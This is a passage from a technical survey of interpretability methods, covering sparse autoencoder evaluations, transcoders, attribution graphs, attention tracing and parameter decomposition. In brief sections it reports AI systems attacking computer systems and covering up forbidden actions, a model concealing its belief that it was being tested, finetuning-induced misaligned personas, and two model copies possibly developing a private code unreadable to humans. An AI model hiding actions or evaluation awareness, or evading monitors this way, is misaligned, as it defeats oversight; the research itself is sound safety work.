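In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary could be the standard one, with a complete set of latents that can't be split into smaller parts. They added latents from a large dictionary to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction by adding information that the smaller dictionary lacked, which showed that it was incomplete.

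Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, to see whether single latents could be broken down further. A latent for Einstein split into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people. The large dictionary was therefore more complete, but its latents were not atomic. They suggest either looking for another method or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

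The Einstein result doesn't settle whether Einstein is a unit for the model. If a later layer uses the sum of the three directions to recall relativity, and doesn't respond this way to other famous German scientists, then Einstein is a unit even though its direction has parts. To find out, a researcher has to look at what later layers do with the direction, which can't be learned from a dictionary trained on one layer's activations.

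Even when a correct set of features exists, the training objective may not distinguish it from others. Tang and colleagues prove that when a dictionary has more latents than there are features, several solutions can have zero reconstruction error, and some of them contain none of the true features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that with enough data, two runs will agree, but only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique.

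In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover known features from artificial activations. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3), although they explained about 67 percent of the variance.

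When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, each of the four types of autoencoder explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a problem for safety work, where the feature of interest may be rare.

The artificial data was so crowded, at 32 features per dimension, that a simple dot-product reading would make dozens of absent features look as strong as the ones present. In a similar test by Tang and colleagues with only 1.3 features per dimension, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered about 84 percent of the features, almost as many as TopK. ReLU and JumpReLU still recovered none at that test's strict threshold. Recovery therefore depends heavily on how many features a real model packs into its stream, which is unknown.

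Tang and colleagues propose a partial remedy called feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some latents towards known feature directions. The method requires knowing some of the features in advance, and it raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features only modestly, from 84.9 to 87.6 percent.

### Dictionaries with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with three versions that could learn only some of their weights:

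- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training can adjust only when and how strongly each latent is active.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions. Training can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder rows that never change, so training can adjust only each latent's threshold and the direction it contributes.

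They tested all of them on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active per token. One measure was the share of variance explained. For probing, they picked the single latent that best separated texts with a concept from texts without it, and measured how accurately it classified new texts. For causal editing, they replaced latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked two things: whether the model now placed the city in Japan, and whether it left other facts alone, such as the language people speak there. The editing score is the average of the two. The results for BatchTopK were:

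| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated descriptions were almost equally accurate for the soft-frozen and fully trained dictionaries, at 0.88 and 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

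Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained dictionaries, but this conclusion relies on picking the best of the three baselines for each measure. Across two models and several layers, trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 comparisons and at causal editing in 20. With only three seeds per dictionary, the remaining comparisons can't establish that the baselines and trained dictionaries are equal.

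The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Its minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn up to 37 degrees from its starting position, which is enough to give it a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of these latents reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature is negligible, but partial alignment may be enough to score well. When they raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows only 18 degrees, variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Probing and editing scores fell much less, to 0.64 and 0.68.

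The editing score was also nearly the same for a working dictionary and a broken one in Llama-3-8B. One frozen-decoder dictionary explained no variance and probed no better than chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, while the fully trained dictionary scored 0.527. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 because it leaves all the other facts alone.

A description score of 0.90 is weak evidence that trained latents are meaningful when nearly random directions score 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues present the comparison as a criticism of the evaluations, and it doesn't prove that the latents are meaningless. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of autoencoder, with several seeds. This is practical because each of their dictionaries took about 12 hours on one GPU.

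### The latents that matter most

Averages over a whole dictionary can hide problems in the latents that appear most often in circuits. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, base their criteria on what an explanation needs: concepts and latents should match one to one, every concept should be covered, no latent should go unused, and few latents should be active on any input. They measured how well more than 600 autoencoders met these criteria, paying particular attention to dominant latents, which account for a large share of the total activation.

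Zhang and Wang tested descriptions of latents by giving a judge model three passages on which a latent had low, medium and high activation, and asking it to put them in order using only the description. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The judge succeeded 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent of the time for the rest. The most dominant quarter scored lower than the rest in roughly two thirds of the autoencoders. In BatchTopK dictionaries, the most dominant quarter scored 61.5 percent and the least dominant 69.9 percent, but Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries had no significant gap. The overall difference is small, so calling dominant latents "functionally polysemantic", as Zhang and Wang do, seems too strong.

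The evidence of redundancy is clearer. Dominant latents had more near-duplicates (latents with a decoder similarity above 0.7). In the typical autoencoder, the most dominant quarter of latents had 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang use the term "sharding" for one form of redundancy, in which two latents contribute nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In a Pythia-160M dictionary, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 tokens in common. Where neither latent was active, adding one's direction had nearly the same effect on the model's output as adding the other's.

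In sharding, unlike absorption, neither latent is a special case of the other. The circuit diagram for one sentence would contain the first latent and the diagram for another sentence would contain the second, even if the model does the same thing in both. Before comparing circuits across prompts, a researcher can check the decoder similarities of the dominant latents and merge near-duplicates that have the same effect when added to the residual stream.

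### Latents against simple tools

Latents could have all these faults and still be useful. To find out, researchers have compared them with simpler tools on practical tasks.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared concept classifiers trained on autoencoder latents with standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, using 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which a short list of meaningful latents should help, including very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. The latent-based classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to the set of available methods gave no consistent improvement over choosing the best standard classifier.

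Steering, which pushes a model's output towards a chosen concept, has a similar record. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) scored steered text on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.89 out of 2, while adding the direction of an SAE latent averaged about 0.17. Adding a standard steering direction, the difference between average activations with and without the concept, did only slightly better, at about 0.24. Much of the gap between prompting and SAE steering therefore seems to come from the difficulty of steering with a single added vector, rather than from the dictionary.

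Steering also depends on which latents are used. When Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, kept only latents with a clear effect on related output tokens, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that use labelled examples. This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated how well latents can steer a model, though prompting is still the easiest option for most concepts.

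*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the most influential test, which compared ways of detecting harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. A linear classifier on the raw activations was nearly perfect. A classifier using a single autoencoder latent couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear classifier on new kinds of request. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

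Linear classifiers also did worse when trained on the dictionary's reconstructions than on the original activations. Some of the information about harmfulness was therefore in the reconstruction error, which no latent represents.

### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

These tests all begin with a known concept, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) object to in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. When a researcher already has labelled examples, a method that learns from the labels has an advantage, but a dictionary needs no labels and can suggest what to look for.

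*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) studied why finetuning a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after finetuning and looked for latents whose activation had increased. One was most active on quotes from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations caused misaligned behaviour, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced that behaviour.

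The dictionary latent suggested that a "toxic persona" was involved without anyone having to guess this beforehand, and steering experiments confirmed it. The idea could also have come from the written reasoning of finetuned reasoning models, which sometimes mentioned such a persona. The result doesn't show that this latent is the correct unit, because a nearby direction might have worked equally well.

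Discovery requires much less of autoencoder latents than circuit analysis does. A latent is useful for discovery if it leads to a successful experiment, even if training with another seed would divide the same subspace differently. A failed search is harder to interpret, because dictionaries can miss rare features. In circuit analysis, every latent in the diagram has to be meaningful and the diagram has to be reasonably complete, so splitting, absorption and instability are much more serious problems.

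### What the laboratories did next

In December 2025, nine months after its negative results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". It now tries to solve problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence goes well and that the team is especially well equipped to work on, and it measures progress with empirical feedback.

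A commenter on the post objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. The objection is fair if a whole field adopts the strategy, but weaker if a single team does.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team previously aimed mainly to understand models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

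One reason Lindsey gives is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring may increasingly have to look at activations. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Interpretability can help investigators find out what a model was "thinking" at the time.

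Both reasons would apply even if dictionaries worked well, so the announcement reflects more than a judgment of autoencoders. Anthropic is still doing some work on them. The June 2026 updates that include Ayonrinde and Lindsey's work also have a post by Der, Kamath and Thompson on a new type of SAE. The post calls the method a valuable tool.

A newer method from Anthropic describes an activation in a paragraph of text instead of a list of active latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation vector into a written description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into a vector. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the final vector as close as possible to the original.

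During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings with independent methods. Such checks are necessary because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, in which phrases carry information that the reconstructor can use but a human reader would miss.

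For an audit, a paragraph that suggests what to investigate may be more useful than a hundred numbered latents. Tracing a circuit still requires units, though, because a paragraph has no parts that a researcher can ablate one at a time and no weights that connect it to a description at the next layer.

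## Replacing layers with transcoders and tracing circuits through them

Autoencoder latents have no fixed weights between them either, because of the neurons in between. A transcoder removes this obstacle by replacing the MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs a vector from itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, turned this idea into a method for tracing circuits. Their transcoder is a much wider MLP layer in which few units are active at once:

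z = ReLU(Ex + c)

ŷ = Dz + b

L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the input to the MLP layer and ŷ is its predicted output. The other symbols mean the same as for an autoencoder, and the loss differs only in its target, which is MLP(x) instead of x.

When latent i is active, it adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, where dᵢ is its decoder column. Latent j in a later transcoder reads the stream with its encoder row eⱼ. Leaving out normalization, the direct contribution of i to the reading of j is

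zᵢ (eⱼ · dᵢ)

The product eⱼ · dᵢ is a virtual weight, like the ones between neurons. It is the same on every input, and only the activation zᵢ varies. If the weight is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2 to latent j's pre-activation. Latent i can also affect j through latents in the layers between them, and each step of such a path has its own virtual weight.

An attention head can carry the contribution to a later position. If the head gives the earlier position an attention weight of α, the contribution is α zᵢ (eⱼ · Wdᵢ), where W is the fixed matrix the head applies to what it moves. The attention weight still depends on the input.

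Because the weights are fixed, researchers can learn about a latent without running any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder row of a latent in GPT-2 Small's first MLP layer by the embedding of every token. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent detects Polish and similar surnames.

Transcoder latents seem to be about as easy to interpret as autoencoder latents. In a blind comparison of 50 latents of each kind from Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the autoencoder latents. That difference is too small to favour either method. However, in the *Sparse Transformer* experiments by Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, a transcoder recovered known units more accurately than an autoencoder.

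### Skip and cross-layer transcoders

Part of what an MLP layer does may be close to a linear function of its input, and an ordinary transcoder needs many latents to imitate it. A skip transcoder handles this part with a separate learned matrix S:

ŷ = Dz + b + Sx

The connections are still fixed, and latent i before the layer now also reaches latent j after it through the weight eⱼ · Sdᵢ. But in GPT-2 Small, S would have about 590,000 entries and no latents, so nobody can label what passes through it.

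A cross-layer transcoder lets each latent write to several layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained such transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from Anthropic. For layer ℓ,

z(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) z(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

Each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder column for that layer's MLP output and for every later one. The virtual weight between two latents is therefore the later latent's encoder row times the sum of the earlier latent's decoder columns for the layers in between. The training loss sums the squared reconstruction errors across all layers. It also includes a sparsity penalty that levels off for strong activations, so it should shrink them less than an L1 penalty does.

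Cross-layer transcoders shorten circuits because models often preserve information by rewriting it in successive layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven latents, all representing Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder represented them all in layer 1. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with ordinary ones.

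Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute because the extra decoder columns give it roughly L/2 times as many decoder weights as ordinary transcoders with the same number of latents, where L is the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 latents per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s.

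### A graph for 36 + 59

An attribution graph shows how latents contributed to a model's output on a single prompt. One of the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues published shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95".

The first step is to replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, which introduces errors that build up from layer to layer. In the 18-layer model, the version with every MLP replaced chose the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts. The test prompts were ones that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

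To study one prompt, they therefore add back what the transcoder missed. As in the circuits of Marks and colleagues, the error at each layer and token position becomes a node, but here its value is constant. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original output on this prompt. They also freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors, as RelP does, so the only nonlinearities left are the latents' thresholds.

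The graph has nodes for input tokens, active latents, errors and possible output tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t is

A(s→t) = zₛ w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up every linear route between them, both straight along the stream and through the frozen attention heads. A single backward pass from a target node gives all the edges into it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains for ordinary transcoders.

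Ignoring constant terms, the edges into a latent add up to its value before the threshold is applied. Suppose a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" receives 1.6 from a latent for the final 6, 1.4 from a latent for the final 9 and 0.2 from an error node. If the threshold is 2.5, the total of 3.2 makes the latent active, but removing either digit's contribution would make it inactive.

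Haiku has latents like this one. It needs some intermediate step because a latent that just adds up one contribution from each digit and applies a threshold can't pick out the sums ending in 5. Its readings for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 have the same total as its readings for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, because the same four contributions appear in both totals. If the first two readings are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, although neither of those sums ends in 5.

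### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of nodes on each other along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output receives an edge of 3 from latent P and an edge of 1 from latent Q. P receives edges of 2 from an input token and 2 from an error node, while Q's only incoming edge is from the token. P's influence on the output is then 0.75 and Q's is 0.25. The token's influence is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and the error node's is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

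The token's share, 0.625, is the graph's replacement score, which measures how much of the output's explanation goes all the way back to the input. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's inputs that come from something other than errors, weighted by the nodes' influence. In the example it is (1 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) / 2 = 0.81. A graph can therefore score high on completeness even when much of the output's explanation goes back to errors instead of the input. On one prompt from a patent, ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 for completeness but only 0.37 for replacement, while cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 and 0.61. CLT-Forge's graphs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B reached about 0.95 and 0.8.

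The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. For a prompt about an acronym, this produced a graph with 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Keeping 95 percent produced a graph with 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. Because the ranking ignores signs, two paths that contribute +3 and −3 both count as important even though they cancel.

The last step in drawing the graph is to group latents with similar roles into "supernodes". Grouping is necessary because latents are often narrower than the concept of interest. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. They grouped and labelled latents by hand, and no automatic method they tried was good enough. *ADAG* (2026) has since automated both tasks, clustering units by their incoming and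 outgoing attributions and using a language model to describe the clusters.

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit. Latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" latent, which activates latents for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum. In these, latents for rough values such as "about 30" lead to one for "about 92". Combining a sum near 92 with a final 5 gives 95.

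Ameisen and colleagues tested this account in the original model by setting groups of latents to the negative of their usual activation. Suppressing the group for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the group for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly identified which part of the calculation would fail but could not reliably predict the new answer.

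Researchers can repeat this procedure on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for generating graphs, and *circuit-tracer* lets users draw them and change the activations of latents.

### What frozen attention leaves out

This method suits arithmetic because the interesting steps happen in the MLP layers, but other behaviours depend on which tokens the attention heads attend to. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the first "Sally", but not why the heads attended to that word, because the method treats the attention weights as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this made the graphs essentially useless. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question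 and left out the step in which the model determined the right answer.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. Before the softmax step that turns scores into weights, a head's score for a pair of positions is a product of the two residual streams with a fixed matrix M between them. If latents describe both streams, the score splits into pairs:

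score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ (dᵢ · Mdⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Here i indexes the latents at the query position (the one that attends), and j indexes those at the key position (the one that receives attention). With 100 active latents at each position, one attention score has 10,000 such terms.

For "Aunt Sally", the largest terms showed heads attending to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the latents for such names on the key side of the relevant heads, and Haiku switched from "Sally" to generic aunt names. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, so later heads had probably been compensating.

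The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When Haiku judged whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour was right, and others did so if it was wrong. Haiku did not seem to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the statement. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

These explanations have drawbacks. The number of possible chains of heads between two transcoder latents grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so to track which head carried an edge, Kamath and colleagues went back to autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. This makes effects through the MLP layers nonlinear again, which is the problem transcoders had solved. The scores also don't fully explain attention weights, because the softmax normalizes across all positions,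 and a position may get a large weight only because the others scored low.

### Dictionaries and replacements for attention

Dictionaries trained specifically for attention may need fewer latents. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* describes a pair of transcoders for a layer of GPT-2 Small, one predicting the heads' queries and the other their keys. They are trained mainly to reproduce the attention pattern, so they don't have to capture differences among positions that get almost no attention. A second round of training learns a mask that removes pairs of latents that aren't needed to reproduce the pattern.

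Each transcoder had 2,400 latents, which gives about 69 million combinations of query latent, key latent and head. The mask removed over 99.9 percent of them and left 25,000 to 51,000, depending on the layer. Most of the removed combinations included a dead latent, because 80 to 95 percent of the latents had died. If 90 percent of each dictionary is dead, about 700,000 combinations involve two live latents, and the mask keeps roughly 4 to 7 percent of those. Many of the surviving pairs were hard to interpret. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for interacting features in queries and keys without training a dictionary.

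Another approach is to replace the whole attention layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Lorsa, which has thousands of heads that each read a single direction from earlier positions and write a single direction to the current one. Only the most active heads contribute to the output, as in a TopK autoencoder. For Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000, of which 128 were active per token. Each replacement layer has eight times as many weights as the original.

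For the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carried the first number to the end. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. The only number that all three respond to is 36. Descriptions of Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M scored about as well as descriptions of autoencoder latents, with no significant difference in 15 of 24 comparisons.

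He et al. also found that about a quarter of the learned heads matched work spread across several of the original heads. They interpret this as attention superposition, in which a layer performs more distinct operations than it has heads. But this evidence depends on the learned heads being the model's real units, which is uncertain for all the same reasons as with autoencoder latents.

Lorsa simplifies the information a head moves more than its attention pattern. Its queries and keys still have 128 dimensions in the Llama model, and groups of heads share them. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa with transcoders and list the pairs of latents that contribute to each Lorsa head's attention. However, replacing both attention and MLP layers may add to the error. Kamath and colleagues tried a different replacement for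 attention layers and found that error nodes dominated their graphs.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses a simpler design for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It gives each original attention head its own sparse encoder, which keeps the heads' contributions separate. Each encoder receives what its head has already gathered, so it can describe what the head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

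### Interference weights

Virtual weights are the same for every prompt, unlike an attribution graph, so in principle a researcher could read the model's general rules from the weights between latents. This worked for addition in Haiku when Ameisen and colleagues considered only latents that were active on addition problems. For instance, latents for sums ending in 5 received input from latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Across all latents, though, many of the largest virtual weights connected latents with no apparent relation.

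Superposition would produce such weights even if every latent were perfectly interpretable. In the toy example with three directions at 120 degrees, suppose a latent writes the first direction, which activates a later latent that reads it. If two other later latents read the remaining directions, the virtual weights from the first latent to these three are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative weights exist only because the directions are not orthogonal.

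Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and multiplied out all the weights between tokens, positions, latents and output tokens, including the paths through its four attention heads. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, which training could not set independently because they all come from the same 2.9 million parameters.

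The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output connects it to "utions", yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues defined two measures to see which weights matter.

Effectiveness is an estimate of how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here, the vector a contains the weight's contribution to the logit of each output token. The variance is across tokens, weighted by their probabilities p, and E is the average over the training text. For a weight w that connects an active source directly to one output token, the effectiveness is ½w² E[s²p(1 − p)], where s is the source's activation and p is the token's probability. With s = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.00045. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, almost 180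 times as much.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed:

helpfulness = E[loss without the weight − loss with it]

A positive value means the weight improves predictions. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful because it can only take probability away from the correct next token. It is also about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", so there was little training pressure to correct it. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size revealed sensible continuations in capital letters, such as the "E" that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

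Large weights can be misleading, but those of a latent for Chinese text were helpful and easy to interpret. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15 percent is still about 50 million weights, or 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1 percent, roughly the original model's size, made performance much worse. These tests also left the transcoder's error in place, so the remaining weights don't account for the whole model.

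A better measure of importance probably wouldn't solve the problem, because so many of the virtual weights help a little. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had positive average helpfulness. If the effects of removing weights added up, keeping 90 percent of the total benefit would take about 2.4 percent of all virtual weights, which is still about 8 million for a one-layer model.

Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and latents are the wrong units for a short description. Suppose 1,000 word-ending tokens each promote 1,000 word-starting tokens. Describing this token by token takes a million weights, all of which may be helpful. A single unit for "end of a word" would need only 1,000 weights in and 1,000 out. Some of the transcoder's latents were also polysemantic, and the attention heads probably were too, so their weights mixed several functions.

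### Does the graph explain the original model?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which may not work in the same way as the original model. The two models produce the same outputs on the chosen prompt because error nodes add back whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct. The outputs would match even if the transcoders had random weights, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

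Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct circuit either. Suppose two properties always occur together in the training text, and the MLP responds only to the first. A transcoder that responds only to the second will predict the MLP's output perfectly on that text, but the graph will show the wrong cause. Interventions on the original model are important because they can expose this mistake by changing one property without the other.

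Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later latents. The graphs' influence scores matched the ranking of these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but agreement became much worse over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were slightly less faithful in this test.

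Some of this agreement comes from the design of the tests. The graph's direct edges are products of the same weights that the intervention uses, so an experiment with attention frozen will almost certainly confirm them. The real test is whether changing latent A affects C through B. In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of latents and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. They often had to push activations well below zero to change the output, which suggests that the latents captured only part of the mechanism.

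Cross-layer transcoders also have a different structure from the models they replace. In the Copenhagen example, ordinary transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph can't show this because the cross-layer transcoder writes all the later contributions directly from layer 1. If the original model does rely on this repeated reinforcement, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

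Error nodes can hide the mechanism altogether. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show how the model recognized the request as harmful. Transcoders may therefore be least informative on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

Arora and colleagues found a neuron circuit for the Dallas question without replacing any layers, and it resembles the transcoder circuit in Haiku. This offers some reassurance that the Haiku circuit is not an artifact of the replacement, but it is only suggestive because the models are different and researchers knew which steps to look for.

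The interventions support using attribution graphs to find hypotheses about particular steps, especially steps a few layers apart, but not to predict the effects of arbitrary changes throughout the model. Ameisen and colleagues take a similar view and test the mechanisms they find case by case. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid the objection by splitting up the model's own weights instead of training new layers to imitate it.

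## Learning components of the weights: parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition writes a model's weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which matter on any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Some part of its weights should matter whenever the model uses this fact, and removing that part should make no difference otherwise. Adding up any selection of the parts gives a model with the original architecture, whereas a transcoder can learn to compute things the original layer could not.

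Such a decomposition is easy to write down for the toy network that stores three features in two dimensions. Its storage matrix has three columns, the directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ at 120 degrees to each other. The matrix is the sum of three matrices that each keep one column and set the others to zero. When only feature 1 is active, only the matrix with w₁ contributes to the output. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, would give two parts, and both would contribute on most inputs.

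### From APD to VPD

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits a model's weights into parts. Each part has a value for every weight, so it can span several layers. Training aims to make the parts add up to the original weights, to have few of them matter on each input, and to keep each one simple. For every input, APD uses gradients to estimate each part's effect on the output, keeps the k parts with the largest effects, and trains their sum to give the same output as the full model. To keep the parts simple, it penalizes the singular values of their matrices, which favours low-rank matrices.

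Braun and colleagues recovered the known parts of three kinds of toy network, with small errors. One kind stored features in superposition, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and a third spread each function over several layers. But APD needs far too much memory to be used on a language model. Splitting a model with 28 million weights into ten thousand parts would require storing 280 billion numbers. The method also depends on a good choice of k and on gradient estimates, which can be badly wrong.

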